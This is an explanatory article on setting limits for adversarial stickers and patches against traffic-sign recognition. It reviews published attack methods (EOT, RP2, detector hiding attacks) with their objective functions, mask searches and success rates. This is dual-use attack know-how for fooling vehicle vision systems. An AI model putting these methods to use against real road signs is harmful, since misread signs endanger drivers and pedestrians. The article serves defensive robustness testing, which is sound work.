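# Setting limits for adversarial patches and stickers on traffic signs

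## What a sticker attack on a sign is and which limits describe it

Traffic sign recognition is vehicle software that finds road signs in camera images and identifies them. Drivers mostly know it from the speed limit shown on the dashboard, though some cars also act on the result. It is now common equipment. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) found evidence of it at 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States. The software uses neural networks, programs that learn to recognize things from large numbers of labelled pictures, and these networks can fail on images that a human driver would read easily.

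An adversarial patch exploits that weakness. It is a visible pattern in one region of the scene that an attacker computes to make a vision model err. A sticker is a patch on an existing sign. No system can withstand every possible sticker, because a big enough one hides the sign from people too. A claim of resistance is therefore meaningful only with stated limits on the stickers' size, placement, number, colours and materials.

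### How a camera system reads a sign

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Mishra, Tailor and Lone, 2026) describes a current design that runs on a small computer in the car. A detector draws a box around anything in the frame that looks like a sign, without identifying its type. The software crops the image to that box plus some margin, and a classifier assigns the crop one of 41 sign types. A tracker links the boxes across frames, so that ten views of one stop sign count as one object. The detector and classifier run on every third frame. For each sign, the software takes the most common of the last five labels and locks it once it has appeared often enough and with enough confidence. After that, only sustained and more confident evidence for another label can replace it.

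Other systems divide the work differently. *Traffic Sign Recognition for Autonomous Driving Using Branched YOLOv2 and Geometric Features* (2026) uses one network to find and name signs as a single task, though the network may still find a sign and name it wrongly. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026), by Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm, combines the camera with lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance and reflected brightness. It also adds a stage that estimates how much of the sign is out of view and whether the rest is readable.

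An error at one stage need not become an error of the vehicle. In the best-known sticker experiment, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) cropped the photographs by hand before classification, so their main results test a classifier without a detector. A real car also captures many images of a sign. After a one-second view, three of the four production cars that Wang and colleagues examined still had the sign in memory a minute after the testers had hidden it.

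Tests on still photographs can also overstate how well a system works when no attacker is present. Mishra and colleagues ran three published sign readers on selected images and then on the videos those images came from. A standard detection score was 20 to 30 percentage points lower on the videos.

### The kinds of attack

The example from here on is a stop sign 30 inches (76 cm) across. FHWA's *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023), the US federal manual of road signs, sets that as the minimum size on single-lane conventional roads, and Eykholt and colleagues attacked a stop sign of the same size.

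Suppose somebody puts black and white stickers on a stop sign. The attack is targeted if it succeeds only when the car reads the sign as Speed Limit 45, and untargeted if any wrong reading counts as a success. A safety requirement should normally count untargeted attacks, since a car that mistakes the stop sign for a yield sign also misses the instruction to stop.

A hiding attack makes a real sign go undetected, while an appearing attack makes the system report a sign that is not there. Stickers on a genuine stop sign suit hiding attacks. For appearing attacks, Wang and colleagues consider posters, printed sheets that replace or cover the whole face of a sign. Because a poster covers the whole face, an area limit either bans it or has no effect. The useful limit is how much the print may differ in appearance from the real sign.

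Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attack as one made with full knowledge of the system. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's inner workings and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. Many attacks fall between the two. In a common black-box method called transfer, the attacker computes a sticker on a model they can inspect and then tries it on the target model.

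### Where patches came from

Early research on adversarial images mostly studied changes too faint to notice. The usual formulation lets the attacker alter every pixel of an image *x*, but none by more than a small amount ε, so that ‖*x* − *x̂*‖∞ ≤ ε for the altered image *x̂*. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) dropped that restriction and replaced part of the image with a pattern optimized over many backgrounds, positions, sizes and rotations, a technique known as expectation over transformation. When they placed the printed patch on a table beside a banana, a classifier's output changed from "banana" with 97% confidence to "toaster" with 99%. A limit on ε cannot describe such a patch. Where a black sticker covers a white letter, pixels go from one end of the brightness scale to the other, so ε would have to span the full scale, which would let the attacker repaint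 the entire picture. A sticker is limited instead by how many pixels it covers, and Brown and colleagues therefore gave patch size as a fraction of the image. They also warned that defending only against small perturbations is not enough, because many models run without a person checking each input and the attacker does not need to be subtle.

### Counting successes

The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate (ASR). Eykholt and colleagues define it over pairs of photographs, one of the clean sign and one of the same sign with the stickers on, both from the same distance and angle. In its untargeted form it is

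$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{\sum_{c}\mathbf{1}\left[f(c)=y \ \text{and}\ f(A(c))\neq y\right]}{\sum_{c}\mathbf{1}\left[f(c)=y\right]}$$

where *c* is a photograph of the clean sign, *A(c)* its partner with the stickers, *f* the model's answer and *y* the correct one. The symbol **1** counts one when the condition in brackets holds and zero when it does not. A sign that the system misses altogether counts as a wrong answer. For a targeted attack, the condition *f(A(c))* ≠ *y* becomes *f(A(c))* = *y\**, with *y\** the answer the attacker wants.

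The attack success rate (ASR) counts only signs that the model reads correctly when clean, so it excludes the model's ordinary mistakes. If a system reads the clean stop sign correctly in 80 of 100 photographs, and the stickers make it misread 20 of those 80, the ASR is 25%. The other 20 photographs don't count. A system that reads few clean signs correctly can therefore have a low ASR and still be of little use on the road, so a limit on ASR needs a minimum clean accuracy next to it.

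Eykholt and colleagues put graffiti-shaped stickers on a real stop sign. Their classifier identified the clean sign correctly at all 15 combinations of distance and angle. With the stickers on, it classified the sign as Speed Limit 45, the target, at ten of them, as Yield at one, and as Stop at the other four. The targeted success rate is therefore 10 in 15 (67%), and the untargeted rate, which counts any wrong label, is 11 in 15 (73%).

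An attack's success rate also depends on whether it is measured per frame or per approach to the sign. Wang and colleagues describe an attack that never works on one stretch of the road and always works on the next, so its average over frames is 50%. If the car remembers what it has seen, a hiding attack with that record always fails, because the car reads the sign on the first stretch, while an appearing attack with the same record always succeeds.

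### The patch budget

The patch budget is the full set of limits on the attacker's stickers. It means little unless two test settings are stated with it.

| Quantity | How to state it | On the 30-inch stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Percent of the sign face | 1% is about 48 cm² |
| Placement mask | Map of the sign face: 1 where stickers may go, 0 elsewhere | Red background open, white letters closed |
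| Number | Count of separate pieces | Two |
| Shape | Permitted outlines, smallest width in cm | Rectangles at least 3 cm wide |
| Colour | List of permitted printed colours | Black and white |
| Material | Named stock and finish | Matte paper |
| Test setting: views | Distances in metres, angles in degrees, light in lux | 5 to 50 m, up to 30° off axis, daylight |
| Test setting: attacker | Access to the model, number of queries and designs | White-box, 20 printed designs |

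The values in the last column only illustrate the form.

Coverage is total sticker area divided by the area of the sign face. A regular octagon 30 inches across has an area of roughly 4,810 cm², so a sheet of A4 paper would cover 13% of it. The same sheet covers 5% of the 48-inch oversized stop sign that the manual also lists, so a limit in square centimetres does not carry over from one sign to another. Brown and colleagues' fraction of the image would be an even worse measure, because the sticker fills more of the frame as the car approaches, while its share of the sign face stays the same.

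The placement mask limits where stickers may go, separately from how much of the sign they may cover. In Eykholt and colleagues' method, it is a grid the size of the model's input image, with ones where the optimizer may change pixels and zeros elsewhere. For a requirement, it is better to draw the mask on the sign itself, in centimetres, so that it applies to any camera. A mask may allow stickers anywhere on the red background while the coverage limit lets them fill only a tenth of the face. It may also be very narrow, as with the edge patches in *The Outline of Deception* (2025).

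Limits on the number and shape of stickers determine how the attacker may divide the covered area. On the example sign, a 10% coverage limit alone would allow either one square 22 cm on a side or 48 stickers of 10 cm² each.

Colour and material should be treated separately because a sticker can match a sign in one but not the other. FHWA requires regulatory signs to be either illuminated or retroreflective, meaning that they send headlight beams back towards the driver. Plain paper that matches the red of the sign at noon will probably look dark against it at night. Material also matters for systems with lidar, since Lazar and colleagues use the strong laser reflection from sign coatings as a cue for finding signs.

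The limits also need to specify viewing distance and light. The 73% for the graffiti stickers averages results that varied widely with distance. At 5 feet (1.5 m) the classifier misread the sign in two photographs out of five; at 15 feet (4.6 m) and beyond it misread all seven. A tester could have reported 40% or 100% for the same stickers and model by choosing the distance. Those photographs stop at 40 feet (12 m), whereas Lazar and colleagues aim to detect signs at 200 m, where a sign may fill only 10 by 10 pixels. If the example sign filled ten pixels across, each pixel would average over more than 7 cm of its face, and the fine detail of a sticker would be lost. Wang and colleagues kept their outdoor tests between 25,000 and 30,000 lux, which is bright daylight, so those tests don't cover dusk.

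The attacker's effort and access are harder to put into numbers, but a requirement should still specify them, because the same system can resist one attacker and fail against another. NIST describes defences that did well against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones, including 13 that a single team defeated by designing attacks for each. In Wang and colleagues' tests, however, stickers computed on openly available models mostly failed against production cars. The term "black-box" alone is not specific enough, because an attacker who may query the system a thousand times can do much more than one who gets a single try.

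### What "robust to stickers" leaves open

Tests can't settle the claim "the system is robust to stickers" because it doesn't specify which stickers it covers. If a tester puts a 5 cm price label near the rim of the example sign and the car reads Stop, a critic can answer that nobody worries about price labels. If another tester tapes an A4 sheet across the letters and the car reads nothing, the supplier can answer that nobody meant a sheet that size.

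A coverage limit of 10% rules out the A4 sheet, but it still lets the attacker use all of that area to cover the word STOP, which might make the sign hard for a human driver to read too. A mask that keeps stickers off the letters prevents this, but still allows either one large block or dozens of small pieces. Even with the number and shape fixed, the two testers can disagree over whether to use glossy red vinyl or grey paper, whether to photograph from 2 m or 50 m, and whether the attacker has seen the model. Any choice the limits leave open can lead two honest testers to different results.

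Published tests can come fairly close to specifying all of these limits. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026) used a transfer attack that covered about 19% of a real Speed Limit 35 sign with two horizontal paper bars. They photographed the sign from 76, 203, 292 and 458 cm and tested four models on the pictures. The models read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases with ordinary training and in 12 of 16 with the paper's proposed training method.

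That description gives the coverage, number, shape, material, distances and access, which is more than most robustness claims include. A drafter would still want the permitted colours, the camera angles, the light, and a rule for where else the bars could have gone. The distances are also short, since a car at 25 mph covers the longest in about 0.4 seconds. The 10 misreadings in 16 are not yet an attack success rate, because calculating one also requires the models' answers for the clean sign from the same four spots.

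The definition of "robust" needs to include the highest attack success rate (ASR) that still counts as a pass and the number of photographs or vehicle approaches used to measure it. With 16 images, one changed prediction moves the ASR by about six percentage points.

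## What two standard attack methods limit and what they leave open

Many attacks on traffic signs build on two methods from 2017, expectation over transformation (EOT) and Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2). Brown and colleagues used EOT to make their toaster patch. Both methods average over many views, but RP2 adds a placement mask, a penalty on colours that printers reproduce badly, and real photographs of the sign.

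Both methods are optimization problems, in which a limit can be either a constraint or a penalty. A pattern that breaks a constraint is not a solution, but the optimizer will accept a penalty whenever the attack gains more than the penalty subtracts. Only a constraint can go straight into a patch budget. The person running the experiment decides everything that neither a constraint nor a penalty covers.

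### Averaging over views: EOT

The older way to compute an adversarial image was to start from one picture and change its pixels until the model gave the wrong answer. A camera on a moving car never takes quite the same picture twice, though, and a pattern that works on one photograph often fails once the angle or the light changes. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, put the changes of view into the optimization itself. Written as a loss that the attacker minimizes, their objective is

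$$\min_{x'}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[-\log P(y^*\mid t(x'))\big]\;+\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[d\big(t(x'),\,t(x)\big)\big]$$

- *x* is the original picture and *x′* the attacker's version of it.
- *t* is one transformation, such as "turn by 10 degrees, shrink to 95% and darken a little", and *t(x′)* is the picture that reaches the model afterwards.
- 𝒯 is the distribution from which *t* comes. It consists of the set of transformations and the probability of each.
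- −log *P*(*y\** | *t(x′)*) is the loss on one view, where *P* is the probability that the model gives to the attacker's target label *y\**. The loss is 0 when the model is certain of the target, about 0.7 when it gives the target 50%, and 2.3 at 10%.
- 𝔼 is the average over 𝒯, with likelier transformations counting for more.
- *d* measures how different the altered picture looks from the original, and λ is the price of that difference.

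An attacker can't average over every possible view, so at each step they estimate the average loss from a random batch of transformations. They work out how each pixel would have to change to lower that loss, make a small change and draw a new batch. Athalye and colleagues used 40 views per step for their 3D objects. *The Outline of Deception* uses four, because each extra view requires more computation. Working out the pixel changes requires access to the model's internals, so EOT in this form is a white-box method.

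Suppose an attacker on the example stop sign is choosing between two patterns and considers one near view and one far view.

| Pattern | Loss, near view | Loss, far view | Mean of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 2.0 | 1.05 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.85 |

An attacker who gives both views equal weight picks pattern B, since 0.85 is below 1.05. An attacker who optimizes over near views alone picks A, since 0.1 is below 0.8. The two attackers choose different stickers under the same limits on size, placement and colour. The choice also depends on how often each view is drawn. If near views make up more than about 61% of the draws, the attacker picks A even though the far view is still included.

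The range of views chosen for optimization also limits the attack. If a supplier optimizes stickers for distances of 2 to 5 m and then photographs them at 30 m, a low success rate may reflect the choice of views as much as the system's resistance. A requirement that specifies test distances should also oblige the tester to optimize over those distances.

The example also shows that average loss and attack success are different quantities. With pattern A, the model assigns the target label a probability of 90% near the sign and 14% far from it. With pattern B, the probabilities are 45% and 41%. Whether B fools the model at either distance depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the other labels. Minimizing average loss is a convenient substitute for maximizing the number of misread photographs, but it doesn't always find the pattern that causes the most misreadings.

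### How wide to make the range

Athalye and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 ordinary photographs, each with a randomly chosen target label. Across 1,000 random transformations of each photograph, the classifier gave the target label 96.4% of the time on average. They then 3D-printed a turtle with an optimized surface pattern. In 100 photographs taken from many sides, the classifier labeled it a rifle 82 times, gave another wrong label 16 times, and labeled it a turtle twice. The attack worked less well on a baseball made the same way, which the classifier labeled as the target, espresso, in 59 photographs.

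"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples", which introduced Expectation over Transformation (EOT), reports that covering a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger change to the picture. An attacker with a fixed patch budget may therefore have to accept a weaker attack at each view to cover more views. The paper also states that EOT does not guarantee that the attack will work at views outside the chosen range.

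Experimenters choose quite different ranges. The table compares Athalye and colleagues' settings for flat pictures with those in *Vision Transformers* (2025), which covers patches against a newer type of image model, and *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026), which studies how long a patch keeps working as the camera moves.

| Source | Rotation | Scale | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athalye and colleagues | ±22.5° | 0.9 to 1.4 | Add or subtract up to 0.05 |
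| *Vision Transformers* | ±20° | 0.25 to 1.25 | Add or subtract up to 0.1 |
| Yuan and Zhang, default | ±20° | 0.7 to 1.25 | Multiply by 0.75 to 1.25 |

A drafter could easily misread the rotation and scale columns. Rotation here means turning the picture in its own plane, like a steering wheel. A camera in a passing car sees very little of this. It views the sign from an increasingly oblique angle, which experimenters simulate separately by shearing the picture or distorting its perspective. "Robust to 20° of rotation" is therefore no evidence about a camera 20° off axis. A sign also grows tenfold in the image as a car closes from 50 m to 5 m, but the widest scale range in the table spans a factor of five and the other two span less than a factor of two.

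Yuan and Zhang measured how much the range of transformations matters. They built 3D reconstructions of 59 real scenes from photographs, fixed a patch covering 20% of an object in each, and rendered the scene from many camera positions. Patches optimized without EOT had almost no effect away from the single view they were made for. A mild version, with rotations up to 5° and scale between 0.95 and 1.05, helped only slightly. The default ranges in the table made the patches work over a much wider region. Widening the ranges to 30° and a scale of 0.6 to 1.4 brought no consistent gain. Geometric changes accounted for most of the benefit, and patches optimized only against blur and noise, or only against loss of camera resolution, failed almost everywhere. If testers report using EOT without giving the geometric ranges, readers can't tell whether the attack was a serious one.

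Simulated views can also mispredict how well a patch works in the real world. Yuan and Zhang printed patches for seven objects, three of them road signs, and compared photographs with images simulated the common way, by warping a flat picture of the patch and pasting it in. For cameras within 1 m and more than 45° off axis, the simulation predicted a 60% success rate, but the printed patches achieved 0.2%. Beyond 3 m and nearly head-on, the simulation underestimated the success rate, predicting 14% when the measured rate was 25%.

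### Building the RP2 objective

Eykholt and colleagues had a similar worry in 2017, and they built RP2 partly on real photographs. Their derivation starts from an attack on one picture:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\; \lambda\lVert\delta\rVert_p + J\big(f(x+\delta),\,y^*\big)$$

Here δ is the change to each pixel of the picture *x*, *f* is the classifier, and *J* is the loss, which falls as the classifier's answer approaches the target label *y\**.

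The other term is the norm penalty. ‖δ‖ₚ combines the pixel changes into one number, which is the sum of their absolute values when *p* = 1 and the square root of the sum of their squares when *p* = 2. The weight λ sets how much this number counts in the attacker's objective. The penalty depends on how much each pixel changes as well as how many pixels change, so it does not directly limit the area of the pattern. Changing 100 pixels by the full brightness scale, from 0 to 1, gives an L2 norm of 10, and so does changing 10,000 pixels by a tenth of the scale. The faint pattern covers a hundred times the area for the same penalty, while a small black sticker on a white letter gets a large penalty for its size.

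In Yuan and Zhang's scenes, the L2 penalty hardly affected where the attack worked, and the results for no, low, medium and high penalties largely overlapped. This helps an attacker who wants a less garish patch. It also means that a drafter can infer very little about how dangerous a sticker is from the penalty weight λ.

RP2 then multiplies the change δ by the placement mask *M*, cell by cell. The change applies in full where *M* is 1 and is removed where *M* is 0, whatever δ the optimizer produces. This is a hard constraint, and the only one in RP2 on where the sticker goes or how much it covers. It also keeps the pattern off the background, which an attacker with stickers can't control.

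RP2 replaces the single picture with an average over many pictures *xᵢ*, drawn from a collection that Eykholt and colleagues call *X*ⱽ. Part of the collection consists of photographs of the actual sign from various distances and angles and in different light. The rest is made synthetically through random cropping, altered brightness and geometric distortion. Eykholt and colleagues argue that synthetic views alone can miss subtle physical effects. Athalye and colleagues object that the attacker has to take and prepare a large number of photographs for every new object, and that the approach doesn't carry over to 3D shapes. The 3D limitation hardly matters for a flat sign. Preparing the photographs takes substantial work, but it is probably manageable for a supplier testing a handful of sign types.

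Averaging over photographs requires the sticker to match how the sign appears in each one. The alignment function *Tᵢ* transforms the pattern in the same way as the sign in photograph *i*, so that one physical sticker corresponds to the right pixels in every picture. If the sign is tilted and half as large, *Tᵢ* tilts the pattern and halves its size too.

The last ingredient is the non-printability score (NPS), a penalty on colours that a printer can't reproduce. With everything in place, the objective is

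$$\min_{\delta}\;\; \lambda\lVert M\cdot\delta\rVert_p \;+\; \mathrm{NPS} \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x_i\sim X^V}\, J\big(f\big(x_i+T_i(M\cdot\delta)\big),\,y^*\big)$$

The attacker prints the result, cuts out the part inside the mask and sticks it to the sign.

### How the mask comes about

Eykholt and colleagues noticed that the mask's position affected how well the attack worked, and they used a two-step search to find good positions.

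1. They ran the optimizer with a mask over the entire sign and the L1 norm as the penalty. The result was a pattern concentrated on the regions where the classifier was most vulnerable.
2. They drew a new mask over those regions and ran the optimizer again, this time with the L2 norm.

The norm is switched because L1 is good for finding the weak spots and L2 is good for filling a region once somebody has chosen it. Changing one pixel by 4 units and changing four pixels by 1 unit each both have an L1 norm of 4. L1 therefore doesn't favor spreading the change, and the optimizer puts it wherever each unit lowers the loss most. The same two changes have L2 norms of 4 and 2, so L2 favors spreading.

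Between the two steps, a person looks at a picture of the L1 result and decides what to keep. The method sets no limit on how many pixels that may be, or in how many pieces. Eykholt and colleagues also shaped some masks to look like graffiti, because people are used to seeing vandalized signs and tend to ignore the vandalism. The stickers' outline therefore came partly from the classifier's weak spots and partly from an idea about what drivers find suspicious. A second team following the same instructions could well end up with a different mask and different coverage.

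The search also depends on the model, because it finds the regions that one classifier is sensitive to, and another classifier may be weak in different regions. A requirement that copies the mask from a published attack may therefore leave the weak regions of a supplier's own classifier untested.

### What RP2 achieved on stop signs

Eykholt and colleagues built two small classifiers for their experiments. They trained LISA-CNN on 17 common American signs from the LISA dataset, and it classified 91% of its test images correctly. They trained GTSRB-CNN on the German GTSRB dataset, after replacing its stop signs with American ones, and it classified 95.7% correctly.

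They first photographed the signs from 15 fixed positions. Five were at 5 feet (1.5 m), at angles from 0° to 60°. Three were at 10 feet, up to 30° off axis, and two each at 15 and 20 feet, up to 15°. The last three, at 25, 30 and 40 feet, were head-on. The steep angles were therefore used only at very short range, and the figures don't cover, for example, a sign seen from 12 m away and 30° to the side.

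For the drive-by test, they mounted a smartphone on a car and started recording about 250 feet (76 m) from the sign. They drove towards it on a straight road at up to 20 mph, then cropped every tenth frame to the sign and classified it. Using every fifteenth frame made no significant difference. The classifier correctly classified the clean stop sign in all the frames they took from two such drives.

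| Attack on the stop sign | Classifier | Targeted success, 15 positions | Targeted success, drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster with a subtle pattern | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Graffiti stickers | LISA-CNN | 66.67% | no figure |
| Black and white art stickers | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white art stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

The target class was Speed Limit 45 for LISA-CNN and Speed Limit 80 for GTSRB-CNN. On LISA-CNN, the success rates of the two kinds of stickers differed by 33 percentage points. The method, model, sign and camera positions were the same, and only the mask and the pattern inside it changed. Eykholt and colleagues suggest that a mismatch of regions may explain the weaker graffiti result.

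A 100% attack success rate can include cases where the wrong label won only narrowly. From 5 feet and 45°, LISA-CNN gave the sign with art stickers 37% for Speed Limit 45 and 31% for Stop, and a slightly different camera might have reversed that result. Results from a few positions also may not hold at the positions between them. At 15° off axis, GTSRB-CNN classified the sign as Speed Limit 80 with 94% confidence from 5 feet, Stop with 75% from 10 feet, Stop with 90% from 15 feet, and Speed Limit 80 again with 97% from 20 feet.

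Hand-cropping favoured the attacker, because it matched the photographs to the pictures used for the optimization. When Eykholt and colleagues cropped at random, keeping at least most of the sign in the picture, the art stickers' targeted success fell from 100% to 70% on LISA-CNN and from 80% to 60% on GTSRB-CNN. The untargeted rates, which count any wrong answer, were 90% on LISA-CNN and 100% on GTSRB-CNN. With hand-cropping, GTSRB-CNN had still read Stop at two of the 15 positions, an untargeted rate of 87%. Random cropping made it harder to force one particular wrong answer, but there was no sign that it helped GTSRB-CNN read the stop sign.

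### Extending RP2 to detectors

Hand-cropping led to an early dispute. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) tested the RP2 stop signs on two object detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, and found that neither was fooled. The paper attributed this to RP2's reliance on someone cropping the image to the sign and resizing it. A detector has to find the sign itself, and the position of the box it draws varies slightly. A pattern that fools it must therefore work despite changes in scale, angle and lighting as well as shifts of the box.

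The RP2 team replied within months in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017). They agreed that detectors were harder to fool and that attacking them required a larger set of simulated conditions, but showed a video in which YOLO recognized a stickered stop sign only when the camera was close. They pointed out that a car that detects the sign from a few feet away probably has too little time to brake.

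The full account came in Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*. They changed three parts of the objective. The first is the loss. YOLO v2 divides a picture into 19 × 19 cells and proposes five boxes for each, 1,805 in all, and a hiding attack has to suppress the stop sign in every one. The loss is therefore the highest probability of a stop sign anywhere:

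$$J_d(x)=\max_{s,\,b}\; P(\text{stop sign}\mid \text{cell } s,\ \text{box } b)$$

Pushing this maximum below the detector's reporting threshold makes the sign disappear.

They also placed and rotated the sign at random in each round of the optimization, because early patterns had stopped working as soon as the sign moved within the picture. The team made these changes synthetically. They had argued for real photographs a year earlier, but now found it too complicated to align the pattern with a varied set of them.

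Finally, they replaced the norm penalty with total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$TV(M\cdot\delta)=\sum_{i,j}\big|(M\delta)_{i+1,j}-(M\delta)_{i,j}\big|+\big|(M\delta)_{i,j+1}-(M\delta)_{i,j}\big|$$

The norm penalty had produced speckled patterns whose detail was lost at a distance, and smoother patterns worked from farther away. Like the norm, total variation does not limit area. It penalises an even change of colour only at the edges, so a large plain block can receive a smaller penalty than a small intricate one.

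The team tested a poster covering the whole stop sign and a pair of rectangular stickers at the top and bottom of a real sign. They recorded several seconds of video per test, starting 30 feet (9 m) away, and counted the frames in which the detector missed the sign. They computed the patterns using YOLO v2 and ran the same videos through Faster R-CNN to see whether the attack transferred.

| Detector | Place | Poster: frames without a detected sign | Two stickers: frames without a detected sign |
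|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | Indoors | 202 of 236 (86%) | 210 of 247 (85%) |
| YOLO v2 | Outdoors | 156 of 215 (73%) | 146 of 230 (63%) |
| Faster R-CNN | Indoors | 189 of 220 (86%) | 146 of 248 (59%) |
| Faster R-CNN | Outdoors | 84 of 209 (40%) | 47 of 249 (19%) |

Two stickers worked as well as a poster over the whole sign in indoor tests on the model the attacker knew. They did much worse on the unfamiliar model. This suggests that the effect of a coverage limit depends on the attacker's access to the model, although each figure comes from one design and a short video. The stickers also failed more often when part of the sign had moved out of the frame, because one of them could then be out of view.

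These figures count every frame without a detection, including any in which the detector would have missed a clean sign too, so they are not quite attack success rates in the sense used so far. To correct for this, Yuan and Zhang subtract the failure rate on the clean sign from the rate with the patch and call the difference attack gain. The detectors' confidence thresholds also differed. The default is 80% for the Faster R-CNN program and 25% for YOLO v2, and a sign is easier to hide from a detector with a higher threshold. A test of a hiding attack should use the vehicle's threshold and state it.

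Eykholt and colleagues also briefly tried an appearing attack. They put several copies of a printed sticker on a wall and a cupboard, and YOLO v2 falsely detected stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. The camera stayed within 10 feet, and they describe the results as preliminary.

### A re-test on other classifiers

LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN became the usual targets for later attacks, so it was unclear whether the high success rates came from the attacks or from two rather weak models. To find out, Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, trained eight classifiers on both LISA and GTSRB and attacked them: these two, a third traffic-sign model (CNN-STN), and five general-purpose networks of similar or smaller size.

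Their attack follows RP2's two steps but chooses the mask automatically. It first optimizes a change over the whole sign and keeps the pixels where the change exceeds a threshold. It then optimizes the pattern inside that mask, with random rotation, shifts, brightness and colour saturation, as in EOT. The inconspicuous version used a mask threshold of 0.1 and penalties that favour small changes in grey tones. The visible version used a threshold of 0.05 and switched off the colour penalty in the second step. The threshold determines how many pixels stay in the mask, so the attack again sets coverage only indirectly.

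On digital images, the older designs were the easiest to fool. All models were trained on LISA, and the inconspicuous attack was meant to make them classify a stop sign as Speed Limit 45. The GTSRB-CNN design did so with 80% confidence and CNN-STN with 89%. Three of the general-purpose networks also did so, but with much less confidence (31% for ResNet18, 35% for DenseNet and 47% for EfficientNet). The other two, MobileNetv2 and ShuffleNetV2, resisted both versions of the attack.

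The visible attack closed much of that gap, raising ResNet18's confidence in the wrong label to 89% and DenseNet's to 90%. Part of the two networks' apparent resistance therefore came from the limits the experimenters had put on the attacker. This is in slight tension with Yuan and Zhang's finding that the L2 penalty hardly matters, but the two results are compatible because Pavlitska and colleagues changed the mask threshold, the colour penalty and the length of the optimization all at once, so their effects can't be separated.

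The researchers physically tested only the three designs made for traffic signs. They printed the altered stop signs, pinned them to a white wall and moved a camera towards them.

| Design | Training data | Inconspicuous attack | Visible attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | LISA | 100% | 100% |
| LISA-CNN | GTSRB | 1.71% | 39.14% |
| GTSRB-CNN | LISA | 52.01% | 61.0% |
| GTSRB-CNN | GTSRB | 2.71% | 4.62% |
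| CNN-STN | LISA | 0% | 0% |
| CNN-STN | GTSRB | 0% | 100% |

The rates are targeted, so a low one doesn't prove that the model classified the sign as Stop. Still, the same design with the same attack recipe went from 100% to under 2% when the training data changed. Pavlitska and colleagues think the smaller size of the LISA dataset caused the drop. Whatever the cause, a published success rate describes one trained model, and a supplier can't use it, high or low, as the rate for another.

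In digital tests, the CNN-STN attack produced over 99% confidence in the wrong label from signs that looked almost untouched. In front of a camera, it failed in three cases out of four. The patterns' faintness may explain part of this gap, but Pavlitska and colleagues say it doesn't explain all of it.

The re-test is a good reason to attack a wider range of models. It doesn't establish that modern classifiers withstand printed stickers, because the five general-purpose networks were never tested on a printed sign. MohajerAnsari and colleagues' test provides some evidence against this. Two ResNets and two vision transformers, all ordinarily trained, mostly misread a sign with paper bars generated by RP2. That was a transfer attack, so an attacker with direct access to the models might do better.

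### Constraints, penalties and free choices

RP2 doesn't limit the area an attack can cover. The same 2018 objective produced both the poster over the entire stop sign and the pair of rectangles, using different masks. The 19% coverage of MohajerAnsari and colleagues' bars also follows from the mask somebody drew. A claim of resistance to RP2 therefore applies to no particular sticker size until somebody adds a coverage limit and specifies who may draw the mask.

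A real attacker can ignore the penalties, so a tester who keeps a strong norm penalty may be testing a weaker attack than the budget allows. If the budget permits black and white stickers inside a given mask, the tester should be free to choose whatever penalty weights make the attack fool the system most often.

| Method | Hard limit | Only penalized | Left to the experimenter |
|---|---|---|---|
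| EOT, as Athalye and colleagues ran it | Pixel values stay between 0 and 1 | Average visible difference from the original | Range of views and their probabilities; penalty weight |
| RP2 for classifiers (2017) | Changes stay inside the mask | Size of the pixel changes; colours that are hard to print | Area, shape and number of pieces in the mask; photographs; choice of norm; penalty weight |
| RP2 for detectors (2018) | Changes stay inside the mask | Differences between neighbouring pixels; colours that are hard to print | The mask; range of positions and rotations; penalty weight; detector threshold in the test |
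| Pavlitska and colleagues' two-step attack | Changes stay on the sign, then inside the computed mask | Size of the changes and departure from grey, both relaxed in the visible version | Mask threshold; penalty weights; range of simulated views |

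## Setting the area limit

"Ten percent" in a paper on adversarial patches can mean a tenth of the camera image, a tenth of the box that a detector draws around the sign, or a tenth of the sign face. Other papers give sizes in inches or centimetres. The same sticker has very different numbers under these measures, so anyone drafting a limit has to convert published sizes before comparing them.

### Converting between the measures

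A stop sign is a regular octagon, which is a square with its four corners cut off. If the sign measures *w* from one flat side to the opposite one, each missing corner is a right triangle with two sides of 0.293*w*. The four corners together take 0.172*w*² from the square, which leaves

$$A = 2(\sqrt{2}-1)\,w^2 \approx 0.828\,w^2$$

A stop sign fills 83% of a tight box drawn around it, and the rest is background. Dividing a patch's share of the box by 0.828 gives the share of the sign face it covers, so a patch that fills 10% of the box covers about 12% of the sign face.

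Some attacks set the patch's size by the length of one side of the box rather than by the box's area. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Luo and Yuan, 2026) tested patches on images of people and made each square patch half as wide as the shorter side of the person's box. If the box is three times as tall as it is wide, the patch fills 8% of it. The same rule would fill 25% of a stop sign's square box and 30% of the sign face.

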